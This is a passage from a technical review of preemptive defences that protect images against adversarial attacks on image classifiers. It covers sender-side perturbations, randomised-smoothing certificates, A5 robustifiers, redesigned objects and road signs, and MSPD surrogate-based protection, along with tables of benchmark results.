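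If a sender protects each image first, the original can lie close to the boundary as long as the protected version does not. In the example, the sender could move the dog and the cat 0.2 each in opposite directions. An attacker with the same budget could at most move each image back to its starting point, and a classifier that separates the two originals would still classify both correctly.

The trainer adjusts each training image within ε_D to lower its loss, runs a PGD attack on the result, and trains the classifier on the attacked version. Running the full bi-level search on every image would be far too slow, so this adjustment ignores possible attacks and takes only one gradient step. On CIFAR-10, where the attack takes ten steps, the extra step adds roughly a tenth to the computation needed for ordinary adversarial training.

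The results fit the argument. On protected images with no attack, the new training gave 88.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 86.72% for an adversarially trained classifier. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figures were 61.01% and 56.24%. The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly favored the older method, because Moon and colleagues chose its best version using test results but took the last version of their own.

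This training fits the classifier to protected images, and the paper doesn't report robust accuracy on unprotected ones. That accuracy is probably lower than an adversarially trained classifier's, because nothing in the training keeps unprotected images away from the decision boundary. A photo site that adopted the scheme might therefore leave users who don't protect their images more vulnerable to attack. The site would also have to retrain its classifier, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of protecting images on the sender's side.

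*Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy and compares it with nine others from the past five years. The size of the loss depends on the budget. Among the settings Bunzel examined, only on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 did some robust classifiers match or beat the ordinary reference model on clean images. Preemptively robust training is less useful in a setting like that.

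### Results against an unaware attacker

Moon and colleagues protected 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and gave the sender and attacker equal budgets. They used a WideResNet-34-10 classifier for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The unaware attacker in these tests had full access to the classifier. In the table, clean accuracy means accuracy on protected images that nobody attacked.

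| Data and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, unprotected | AutoAttack, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Adversarial | 86.72% | 51.68% | 81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Preemptively robust | 88.54% | not given | 82.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Adversarial | 90.85% | 71.21% | 83.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Preemptively robust | 92.57% | not given | 89.32% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Adversarial | 56.24% | 27.52% | 47.14% |
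| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Preemptively robust | 61.01% | not given | 48.24% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | Adversarial | 55.05% | 27.58% | 43.32% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | Preemptively robust | 61.60% | not given | 43.60% |

Protecting the images helped much more than the special training did. With an ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, protection alone added 30 points and the training added one more. The training helped most on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget, where it added nearly six points. On ImageNet, the training mainly improved clean accuracy. With the ℓ2 budget, for example, it raised clean accuracy by more than six points but accuracy under attack by only 0.28 points.

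On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, protection raised the share of correctly classified images that survived an ℓ∞ attack from 60% to 94%. On ImageNet, the share rose from 49% to 84%.

Some of the protection is specific to the attack used in the search. Under the ℓ∞ budget, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy on the protected ImageNet images only from 56.24% to 55.79%. AutoAttack reduced it to 47.14%, almost nine points lower than PGD did. On unprotected images, the two attacks differed by only 4.5 points. A search that included stronger inner attacks might close some of this gap, but it would be slower.

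These classifiers are old, and newer ones have less room to improve. Wang and colleagues ran their comparison on the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. The bi-level search raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by about eight points but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.9% to 92.4%. Across ten robust CIFAR-10 classifiers of different ages, average robust accuracy rose from 61.0% to 73.1%.

On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 67.0% to 71.6% for a Swin-L network. The test images were probably easier than usual, since the network classified 93.0% of them correctly without an attack, compared with its usual accuracy of closer to 80%.

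Wang and colleagues studied senders who do not know the target classifier, so they computed the protection on a different model. A sender with access to the target would probably do better. In the retest, the method still helped modern robust classifiers, though by much less than the 30 points reported in the original paper.

To see what the search does to a picture, Moon and colleagues raised both budgets until the changes were easy to see. Colours became more vivid and edges crisper, and the search emphasised features that a person would also use, such as the snow on a mountain or the colour of a fox's fur. Liang and Pun complain that changes computed this way are opaque to people, but they also noticed the stronger textures and contrast, which suggested a much simpler method to them.

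### Images for a smoothed classifier

All of these results are empirical. Randomised smoothing can instead certify that a classifier's answer stays the same within some ℓ2 distance of a given image. Moon and colleagues tested whether their search could increase that distance.

A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing that answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, where p is above one half, the answer is safe within an ℓ2 distance of

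R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with σ and p. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change, placed so that the copies keep the winning label with probability p. Moving the image a distance r towards that surface reduces the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is still above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For every other classifier consistent with σ and p, the probability is at least as high.

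Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a large sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a distance. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified distance is just under 4σ. Certifying a large distance therefore requires a lot of noise, which makes the images harder to classify. The ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate on unattacked images with σ = 0.25 but only 44% with σ = 1.0.

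On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires at least 97.7% of noisy copies to get the right label. On ImageNet, with σ = 1.0 and a budget of 3.0, the requirement is 99.87%. Many images fall slightly short. The sender can add a defensive perturbation that moves such an image to a nearby point where the noise changes its label less often, raising p above the threshold.

The bi-level search needs only one change for this. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so the program averages the classifier's probabilities over several noisy copies of the image and takes the loss of that average. Moon and colleagues used five noisy copies at each step of the search and 100,000 to certify the finished image.

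| Data, noise and ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy, unprotected | Clean accuracy, protected | Certified accuracy, unprotected | Certified accuracy, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, budget 0.5 | 82.84% | 84.72% | 55.58% | 77.95% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, budget 3.0 | 47.02% | 52.66% | 12.68% | 27.89% |

Certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the certified error, rose by 22 points on CIFAR-10 and more than doubled on ImageNet. These are the strongest results in the paper because they hold against any attack on the protected image that stays within the budget. Clean accuracy rose too, probably because the certification procedure gives no answer when the vote is close, and protected images produce fewer close votes.

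Moon and colleagues also attacked smoothed classifiers directly, using less noise and a version of PGD that averages over noisy copies. With ten restarts, the attack left accuracy at 53.01% for unprotected CIFAR-10 images and 89.98% for protected ones. On ImageNet, where the budget was much larger, accuracy was 8.61% without protection and 57.24% with it. These classifiers were trained on noisy images but not adversarially, so the method can work without adversarial training. The ImageNet figure is not certified, and a stronger attack might lower it.

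Smoothing has improved since 2019. Newer versions use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove most of the noise before classification, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes. No single noise level works well for both small and large distances, so the paper's method predicts a suitable σ for each image and certifies that the prediction is stable, which takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5, this gave a relative improvement of 15.6% over earlier methods that adapt the noise. Moon and colleagues instead keep the noise fixed and adapt the image to it. The two ideas could work together, but Moon and colleagues tested only the 2019 version of smoothing, and some of the images their search rescued may not need help with newer versions.

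### The cost of protecting one image

With 100 updates and 20 attack steps in each, the search computes about 2,100 gradients for a single image. A smoothed classifier needs about 10,500, because the search uses five noisy copies at every step. Wang and colleagues timed the search without smoothing on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, at 33.92 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 37.84 seconds for an ImageNet image.

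The two times are close even though the ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels, so much of the time is probably overhead from running thousands of small steps one after another. A sender with many images could reduce the average time per image by processing them together. This wouldn't help someone uploading one photograph, and a phone is much slower than an A100.

Most of the updates add little robustness. When Wang and colleagues cut the search from 100 updates to two, the time for a CIFAR-10 image fell to 0.56 seconds, and robust accuracy on the newer classifier fell only from 82.2% to 80.5%. Half a second might be acceptable for a photo upload, at least on fast hardware, but not for live video.

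Smoothing also adds computation at the receiving end. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. A service that needs only a prediction, without a certificate, can use far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image.

Frosio and Kautz considered a similar image-by-image search and called it "hardly usable in practice", because the sender has to run the classifier and then solve a new optimisation problem for every image. Their trained network needs only one pass per image.

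## Certified protection, and networks that protect data as it is captured

Frosio and Kautz call their method A5, short for Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks. A5 computes an upper limit on the damage that any attack within the budget could do and changes the image to lower that limit, whereas Moon and colleagues test each candidate image by attacking it. In the practical versions of A5, a small neural network called a robustifier produces the change.

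Moon and colleagues certified protected images in 2022, so Frosio and Kautz overstate slightly when they describe A5 as the first certified preemptive defence. The earlier certificates came from randomised smoothing and covered ℓ2 attacks. A5's certificates cover ℓ∞ attacks and involve no random sampling, and the receiver classifies each image only once.

### Bounding the scores under attack

The simplest way to get such a limit is interval bound propagation, or IBP. A program starts with the lowest and highest value that the attacker could give each pixel, and works out the lowest and highest value that each layer of the network could then produce. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. If c holds the midpoints of the input ranges and r holds half their widths, the output ranges are

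low = Wc − |W|r + b

high = Wc + |W|r + b

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. Between the linear layers, most networks apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so the program can simply apply ReLU to both ends of each range.

IBP's ranges always contain every possible value, but they can be much wider than necessary. For example, a tiny network with inputs x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.5 might compute a "dog" score of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 0.7 and a "cat" score of ReLU(x₂) = 0.5, so it predicts "dog". With an attack budget of 0.1, x₁ can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 and x₂ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The dog score lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the cat score between 0.4 and 0.6. IBP cannot certify the prediction because the lowest dog score is below the highest cat score.

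In fact, no attack within the budget can succeed. The dog score is lowest when x₂ is 0.4, and the cat score is highest when x₂ is 0.6, but x₂ cannot have both values at once. The dog score always exceeds the cat score by exactly x₁, which is at least 0.1.

Linear relaxation avoids this error by tracking how each value depends on the inputs. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative is already a straight line. If its input z can have either sign, the program encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For inputs from −1 to 3, for example, the output is never more than 0.75z + 0.75 and never less than z. The program then combines the lines for all the ReLUs into one linear formula that gives a lower bound on the right class's lead over another class. It minimizes this formula by setting each input to whichever end of its range lowers the result, as the attacker did with the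 toy classifier. In the two-input example, both ReLUs always have positive inputs, so this method gives the exact answer of 0.1.

CROWN, a version of full linear relaxation, is too slow for training large networks because it repeats this calculation for every layer. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a compromise called CROWN-IBP, which A5 uses. It gets the ranges for the hidden layers from IBP and uses linear relaxation only for the final scores, working backwards from the last layer. IBP takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. The backward step takes about as long as one ordinary pass per class, which is manageable when there are only ten classes.

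On an ordinary network, the ranges usually grow so wide from layer to layer that they certify nothing. Certified training addresses this by including the bound in the training loss. The trainer gradually raises the attack budget from zero, and the network learns weights that give tight bounds. These bounds may be tight for only one bounding method. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with IBP on the MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3. Its certified error was 10.68% when they checked it with IBP but 65.26% with CROWN, which is normally the tighter method.

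Certified training also lowers accuracy a lot. The CROWN-IBP classifier for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a certified error of 66.94% and misclassifies 54.02% of unattacked images.

### From the bounds to a defensive perturbation

A5 summarises the bounds in a margin for each wrong class j. It is the lowest possible score of the right class y minus the highest possible score of class j:

m_j = s_y(low) − s_j(high)

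If every margin is positive, no attack within the budget can change the answer. In the example, the IBP margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If the sender raises x₁ from 0.2 to 0.35, the lowest dog score becomes 0.65 and the margin becomes 0.05, which certifies the input. The original was already safe, so the sender had to make this change only because the bound is loose. Tighter bounds let the sender change the image less.

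To lower the risk for all classes at once, A5 combines the margins into a single loss, the worst-case cross-entropy:

E = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), summed over all wrong classes j

In the example, E falls from 0.744 to 0.668. Any E below 0.693 is enough for a certificate, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1, so every margin must be positive. The search by Moon and colleagues uses the same threshold but applies it to the loss after a simulated attack, and a stronger attack could cause a higher loss. No attack within the budget can raise the loss above E.

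The defensive perturbation also has to stay within ε_D. A5 computes each of its values d_k from an unrestricted number z_k with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

d_k = 2ε_D · [1/(1 + exp(−z_k)) − 0.5]

When z_k is zero, the pixel value stays the same. As z_k becomes very large or very negative, d_k approaches +ε_D or −ε_D but never passes it. The optimiser can therefore set z to any values without breaking the limit.

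The certificate covers every image within ε_A of the protected one, so it holds even against an aware attacker with full access to the classifier. It doesn't guarantee that the certified answer is right. Frosio and Kautz can include certified but wrong answers in their certified errors because they know the true labels of the test images, which a sender usually doesn't.

### One image at a time, or a trained robustifier

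A5/O, the offline version, uses the true label to optimise z separately for each image. Frosio and Kautz use it only as a baseline and to find out what attack-resistant images look like.

A5/R trains a robustifier for a fixed classifier. The robustifier takes an image and outputs z. The training program computes E for each protected training image, using its true label, and adjusts the robustifier's weights to lower the average E. Once trained, the robustifier needs neither the label nor the classifier.

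The robustifiers are very small. The one for MNIST has two layers and about 1,100 weights, and the one for CIFAR-10 has three layers and about 112,000. The larger network needs about 115 million multiplications to protect a 32-by-32 image, which should be easy for a phone. A full-HD video frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels, so it would need about 230 billion. Frosio and Kautz give no timings for a robustifier running inside a camera.

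A5/RC trains the robustifier and the classifier together. It starts with a robustifier from A5/R and a classifier that has had certified training, then adjusts both to lower the same loss. The receiver has to install the new classifier, so this version loses the advantage of leaving the receiver's system unchanged. Training is also sensitive to the learning rate. When the rate was too low, the pair hardly improved on A5/R, and when it was too high, training became unstable. At some settings, the finished pair misclassified 88.66% of the digits, about as bad as guessing.

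### Certified errors on digits

Digit images are mostly pure black and white, so researchers test them with much larger budgets than they use for photographs. In the table, the budgets for the attack, the defence and the classifier's original training are all 0.3, or 30% of the full range from black to white.

| MNIST, ε_A = ε_D = 0.3 | Error without attack | Error under AutoAttack | Certified error |
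|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1.41% | 7.06% | 9.98% |
| A5/O | 1.31% | 2.91% | 3.40% |
| A5/R | 1.32% | 1.86% | 1.99% |
| A5/RC | 0.94% | 1.15% | 1.59% |

The 9.98% baseline is somewhat weak. Zhang and colleagues reached 7.02% without protecting the images, by training the classifier at 0.4 instead of 0.3, and Frosio and Kautz got 7.68% when they did the same. Starting from that classifier, A5/R still lowered the certified error to 2.88%, so most of the improvement comes from A5/R and not from the weak baseline.

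Even with a defence budget of 0.1, a third of the attack budget, A5/R reduced the certified error from 9.98% to 4.81%. Raising the defence budget from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced the error only from 1.99% to 1.83%. On a classifier that had no certified training, neither A5/O nor A5/R certified any digit images.

Surprisingly, A5/O did worse than A5/R. A5/O is given the correct label and works on each image individually, so a good enough search should match or beat the robustifier. The search probably gets stuck. One sign of this is that on CIFAR-10, when A5/O could change each value by up to eight levels, the typical change was about 2.6 levels, compared with 7.8 for the robustifiers. A5/O's results are therefore not an upper limit on what protection can achieve.

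A5/RC also needed more varied training images. Frosio and Kautz randomly shifted and rotated the digits during joint training. Without this step, the certified error was 3.02%, worse than with A5/R. Overfitting seems to be a greater risk when two networks adapt to each other.

On FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, A5/R lowered the certified error from 22.92% to 15.75%, and A5/RC lowered it to 15.53%. The defence budget was 0.3, three times the attack budget.

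### Certified errors on photographs

For CIFAR-10, Frosio and Kautz measured a certified error of 67.11% for the classifier published by Zhang and colleagues. For each of several defence budgets, they then varied the attack budget assumed when computing A5's protection. The table gives the setting with the lowest certified error for each defence budget, always tested at an attack budget of 8/255.

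| CIFAR-10, ε_A = 8/255 | Error without attack, ε_D = 8/255 | Certified error, ε_D = 8/255 | Error without attack, ε_D = 32/255 | Certified error, ε_D = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/O | 52.36% | 59.58% | 45.68% | 49.74% |
| A5/R | 54.54% | 61.16% | 51.70% | 57.43% |
| A5/RC | 50.74% | 59.49% | 35.26% | 42.76% |

Frosio and Kautz emphasise a 24-point drop in certified error, from 67.11% to 42.76%. This requires a defence budget of 32/255, four times the attacker's. Each colour value can then move by up to 32 levels, an eighth of the full range, and the robustifier changed most values by nearly that much. The protected photographs have visibly stronger contrast and colour. With equal budgets, A5/R lowers the certified error by about six points and A5/RC by about eight.

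With a defence budget of 16/255, twice the attack budget, A5/RC reached 44.22%, within two points of its best result.

Frosio and Kautz also ran the joint training with a defence budget of zero, which leaves the images unchanged and trains only the classifier. The certified error rose to at least 70.63%, so the extra classifier training alone doesn't explain the improvement in A5/RC.

Certification greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. With equal budgets, the A5/RC classifier labels 49% of protected images correctly when nobody attacks them. At the same budgets, the adversarially trained classifier that Moon and colleagues used labeled more than 80% correctly, even under AutoAttack. That accuracy isn't guaranteed, but most senders would probably prefer it. A5 makes more sense for tasks like digit recognition, where certified classifiers are already accurate.

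The bounds were tight in the equal-budget A5/R setting, where the error rate was 60.85% under AutoAttack and the certified error was 61.16%. Only about 0.3% of the images were neither misclassified, with or without the attack, nor proved safe by the bound. The gap was larger for some A5/RC settings. When joint training assumed an attack budget of only 4/255, for example, the error rate was 54.01% under AutoAttack, while the certified error was 64.31%.

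### How much of the answer is in the perturbation

With a large enough defence budget, a sender who knows the label could write it into the pixels, and the classifier would hardly need the photograph. Results on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, suggest that A5/O does something like this. The defence budget was 16/255, and the classifier had been through certified training at only 1/255. A5/O lowered the certified error from 84.80% to 25.08% and the error on unattacked images from 75.33% to 18.14%. The classifier was the same in both cases, and the photographs differed only in the added perturbation.

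Frosio and Kautz noticed patterns in the perturbations that were specific to each class. A5/RC, which does not use the label, reduced the certified error only from 84.80% to 78.54%. This drop is the more realistic estimate of what a sender could gain. Frosio and Kautz stopped training A5/RC after three days, while the loss was still falling, and concluded that large image collections remain difficult for A5.

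A robustifier may also learn to recognise the object and encode a hint about its class in the image. In A5/RC, the classifier can learn to use such hints, which may explain some of the large drop in its error on unattacked images. This may be acceptable, because the attacker can't reach the robustifier. But if the sender's device can recognise the object well, it might as well send the label along with the image.

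### Certified training since 2023

A5 depends on the classifier's certified training, and its CIFAR-10 classifier dates from 2019. Newer training methods have improved little on it at the same attack budget, 8/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy that IBP, CROWN-IBP and two newer methods can reach after automatic tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four performed about equally well overall. IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the strongest guarantees for classifiers with high clean accuracy, and the newer methods gave the strongest guarantees when certified accuracy had priority.

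At 2/255, the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP, which combine bounds with ordinary adversarial attacks during training, were clearly ahead. A version of A5 built on one of them might do better at small attack budgets. However, Kaulen and colleagues certified their classifiers with an exact verifier that could run for up to 1,000 seconds per image, whereas A5 needs a bound that it can compute quickly and differentiate.

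The comparison also casts some doubt on published certified errors, because researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on a separate set of images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method. The lowest figures for A5 also come from the best of several settings on the test images, so they are probably a little too low.

### Objects that are easier to recognise

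Sometimes the designer of a system controls the object in front of the camera as well as the software behind it. A drone operator, for instance, can repaint a landing pad. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed objects to be easier for a classifier to recognise in bad weather, with poor cameras and from unusual angles. They did not test the objects against attackers.

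One of their methods designs a printed patch for each class. The program starts with random pixels and repeats these steps:

1. Take a training image of the class and place the patch on it at a random position, size and angle.
2. Compute how each pixel of the patch affects the classifier's loss.
3. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker could use almost the same program to make a patch that causes mistakes, by raising the loss instead of lowering it. Random placement makes the patch work anywhere in the picture. For a texture that covers a whole object, Salman and colleagues rendered a 3D model against random backgrounds. They approximated the gradient from the position of each texture pixel in the rendered picture, ignoring effects such as lighting.

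A patch covering 5% of an ImageNet photograph raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 points across 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, that were not used in training. Each photograph carried the patch for its own class, so the classifier may often have recognised the patch and not the object. This may not matter to someone labelling their own equipment, but the same patch on a different object could cause a mistake. QR codes, which also carry a label, did much worse on the damaged pictures.

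Salman and colleagues ran the robot tests in a simulator. They gave a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a truck new textures and viewed each object from 1,000 camera positions at each of five locations. The classifier recognised the new versions more often than the originals in both clear and simulated bad weather. A simulated drone also landed faster and more reliably on a landing pad with an optimised surface.

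In a real-world test, they taped printed patches to four household objects and photographed each object from 18 angles, with and without the patch. With the patch, accuracy rose from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, from 22% to 44% for an eggnog container, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 67% to 83% for a toy warplane. Across all four objects, 27 of 72 photographs were classified correctly without the patches and 48 of 72 with them. The sample is small, but the patches still improved accuracy after being printed and photographed with a phone under real lighting.

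### Characters and road signs that resist attack

Frosio and Kautz combined this idea with certified bounds. They redesigned 62 characters so that a photograph of any of them would be hard to attack on its way to a text-recognition program. The protection is in place before the camera takes the picture, so it could also help against an attacker on the cable between the sensor and the processor, where software protection comes too late. The designer also knows the correct label for every character.

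The camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, so the program optimises each character over many simulated pictures. To make each picture, it shifts and rotates the character slightly, distorts its perspective, and adds blur, noise and small changes of colour. It computes E for each picture and adjusts the character to lower the average. A5/P changes only the characters, while A5/PC also trains the classifier. The attack budget was 0.1. The defence budget was 1, so any pixel of a character could change from black to white or back, though the finished characters still look much like the originals.

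| 62 characters, ε_A = 0.1 | Certified error | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100.00% | 0.89% |
| CROWN-IBP classifier | 13.85% | 3.85% |
| A5/P | 11.84% | 3.08% |
| A5/PC | 4.20% | 0.73% |

New shapes alone lowered the certified error by only two points. Training the classifier along with them brought the error down to 4.20% and removed the usual loss of accuracy on unattacked characters. Some of this improvement may be due to longer training, since A5/PC trained the classifier on about 630,000 more pictures after its certified training. Frosio and Kautz did not compare it with a classifier given the same extra training on the original characters. They also simulated all of the photographs and did not test printed characters.

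They also suggested road signs as an application. Shua, David and Sharif (2024) later tried this, though without certified bounds, in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*. They redesigned seven traffic signs by changing the symbol inside each one and the symbol's colour, but kept each sign's shape because it has a meaning of its own.

For each sign, they adversarially trained classifiers with several alternative symbols and kept the symbol that gave the highest robust accuracy. To optimise the colours, their program trained the classifier briefly, attacked pictures of one sign, moved the colour of its symbol slightly in the direction that lowered the loss, and went on to the next sign. They had to keep training the classifier throughout, because one that had already adapted to the old colours was most robust on those colours.

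The new signs raised robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 from 49.25% to 74.43%, and clean accuracy from 87.84% to 93.47%. A second set of signs, designed to withstand stickers covering about 5% of the picture, raised accuracy under that attack from 67.53% to 83.86%. The colours contributed more than the symbols. Choosing colours at random or spreading them as far apart as possible did not work nearly as well, so bright, distinct colours alone do not explain the improvement.

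Shua and colleagues also asked 108 people to identify the signs. Average accuracy was 94% for the standard designs, 93% for the set that withstands stickers and 90% for the set that withstands small perturbations. Only the drop to 90% was statistically significant. Drivers have to read signs at speed, so losing even a few percentage points of accuracy could matter more than the gain in robustness.

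The signs and attacks were simulated in software, and the study used only seven signs, while real road networks use at least 43. Shua and colleagues write that the method is not ready for use, and suggest that licence plates might be easier to change than road signs. They also used a leading verification program to try to certify the pictures that AutoAttack had failed to break. The program found no successful attack on their main classifier, but it did not prove any of the pictures safe, even with up to ten minutes for each. That classifier was trained adversarially, which does nothing to keep the verifier's bounds tight.

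## Protecting images for classifiers the sender has never seen

Someone who posts a photograph rarely has access to the site's classifier and may not know which model the site runs. The same photograph may end up on several sites with different models. Moon and colleagues designed their search around a classifier the sender can run, and Frosio and Kautz trained each robustifier for one particular classifier. A sender without access to the target classifier needs protection that also works on models other than the one used to create it.

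Wang and colleagues' method, Minimal Sufficient Preemptive Defense (MSPD), computes the protection on a surrogate model. Liang and Pun's Fast Preemptive Robustification (FPR) is a sharpening filter that uses no model.

### How MSPD computes the protection

MSPD uses two models on the sender's side. An ordinary, accurate classifier supplies the label, and a robust surrogate supplies the gradients. Earlier methods used one model for both, which forced a compromise because robust classifiers make more mistakes on clean images. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate is PreActResNet-18, a small adversarially trained network with 11 million parameters. For ImageNet, it is a ViT-S with 22 million. Both are public, so the sender doesn't have to train anything.

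The method then works as follows:

1. **Label.** The accurate classifier guesses what the image shows.
2. **Forward step.** The program makes 20 copies of the image with different random noise, computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss on each copy and averages the results. It then moves the image against the average gradient g, which lowers the loss: x ← Π[x − αg].
3. **Backward step.** The program averages the gradients of 20 noisy copies again, but this time it attacks the image: x_adv = Π[x + αg]. It then reverses the attack by replacing x with 2x − x_adv, the point equally far from x on the opposite side.

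In the earlier example with three input numbers, an attack on (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) gives (0.1, 0.4, −0.1), if negative values are allowed. Applying the opposite changes to the original input gives (0.5, 0, 0.3), the same protected input as before.

Wang and colleagues argue that the two kinds of step complement each other. Many forward steps in a row raise the surrogate's confidence quickly, but they also fit the change to that one model. Many backward steps follow the path of an attack and move the image away from several wrong classes, which should spread the change over more directions and make it more useful for an unseen model. Their proof of this assumes much of what it needs to show, namely that the backward gradients overlap with the directions in which both models are vulnerable.

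The argument also doesn't apply to a single step. From the same starting point and with the same gradient, the backward step gives 2x − (x + αg) = x − αg, which is the forward step. On CIFAR-10, one smoothed forward step and one smoothed backward step each gave a robust accuracy of 86.5% under PGD, and taking one of each gave 88.1%. The improvement probably comes from recomputing the gradient after the first move, and two forward steps might do as well. Wang and colleagues list no variant that takes two forward steps with the same pair of models.

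More surprisingly, one forward step without any noisy copies protected images better than the full bi-level search with 100 updates. The target's accuracy under PGD was 77.1% without protection, 84.5% with the full search, and 86.1% with the single step. This is surprising because the bi-level search is designed to test the image against an attack, and the forward step never does.

The choice of models probably explains most of this. In the comparison, the bi-level search used one fine-tuned robust model for both the label and the gradients. When Wang and colleagues combined one forward and one backward update from the older methods, accuracy under AutoAttack was 80.9%, compared with 86.3% for MSPD. The noisy copies added only 0.7 points under PGD, so they can't account for much of that gap. A bi-level search with MSPD's two models would have been a fairer baseline.

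### Why protection carries over between models

The sender knows the surrogate's gradient g_s but not the target's gradient g_t. What matters is the angle θ between them, usually given as the cosine similarity:

cos θ = (g_s · g_t) / (‖g_s‖ ‖g_t‖)

This is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the sender moves the image a short distance d against g_s, the target's loss changes by approximately

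−d · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ

So with a cosine of 0.5, a step computed on the surrogate lowers the target's loss about half as much as an equally long step computed on the target. With a cosine near zero, the step has almost no effect on the target's loss. (Wang and colleagues' formula has cos² θ instead, apparently because they count the angle twice, but the conclusion is the same.) A lower loss doesn't guarantee that an image will resist attack, as they acknowledge, though on robust classifiers images with a lower loss usually do.

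They measured the similarity between five surrogates and one target, an adversarially trained transformer called XCiT-L12:

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained | Parameters | Gradient similarity | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | no | 0.9 million | 0.005 | 0.02 s |
| WideResNet-28-10 | no | 36.5 million | 0.012 | 0.04 s |
| WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 36.5 million | 0.209 | 0.04 s |
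| WideResNet-94-16 | yes | 356 million | 0.484 | 0.23 s |
| PreActResNet-18 (chosen) | yes | 11.2 million | 0.490 | 0.02 s |

The gradients of the ordinary surrogates were no closer to the target's than random directions would be, since two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.018 in absolute value. Protection computed on these surrogates raised the target's accuracy under PGD only from 60.2% to about 61%, while protection computed on the chosen surrogate raised it to 78.7%.

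Adversarial training seems to make different networks rely on the same visible features. When Wang and colleagues plotted the perturbations for a picture of a car, the robust models produced similar car-shaped patterns, while the ordinary ones produced noise. The target classifier has to be robust too, since MSPD gives an ordinary classifier almost no extra protection against a white-box attack.

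Senders still have to choose the surrogate by trial and error. The largest network protected images no better than one with a thirtieth of its parameters, and the paper finds no consistent link between a surrogate's size, architecture or own robustness and the protection it gives. A sender without access to the target could test several surrogates on public robust classifiers and hope that the target resembles them.

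### Results on unseen classifiers

In the main tests, the attacker had the target's gradients but didn't know about the protection. The sender and attacker each had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacker's budget was measured from the protected image. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Target | No protection | Bi-level search | MSPD |
|---|---|---|---|
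| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 74.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10, average of ten classifiers | 61.0% | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 67.0% | 71.6% | 78.2% |

All ten CIFAR-10 classifiers improved. The most robust one gained the least, 12.3 points, and a ResNet-18 gained the most, rising from 51.4% to 72.9%. One target with the same architecture as the surrogate but different weights gained 19.1 points, about as much as several unrelated networks, so the method doesn't seem to depend on matching architectures.

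The sender also doesn't know which attack will be used. MSPD computes its protection within an ℓ∞ budget, but it also raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, from 70.4% to 83.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.3% to 68.2% on ImageNet. When the attacker's ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 was 16/255, twice the sender's, MSPD raised accuracy under PGD from 38.0% to 60.3%.

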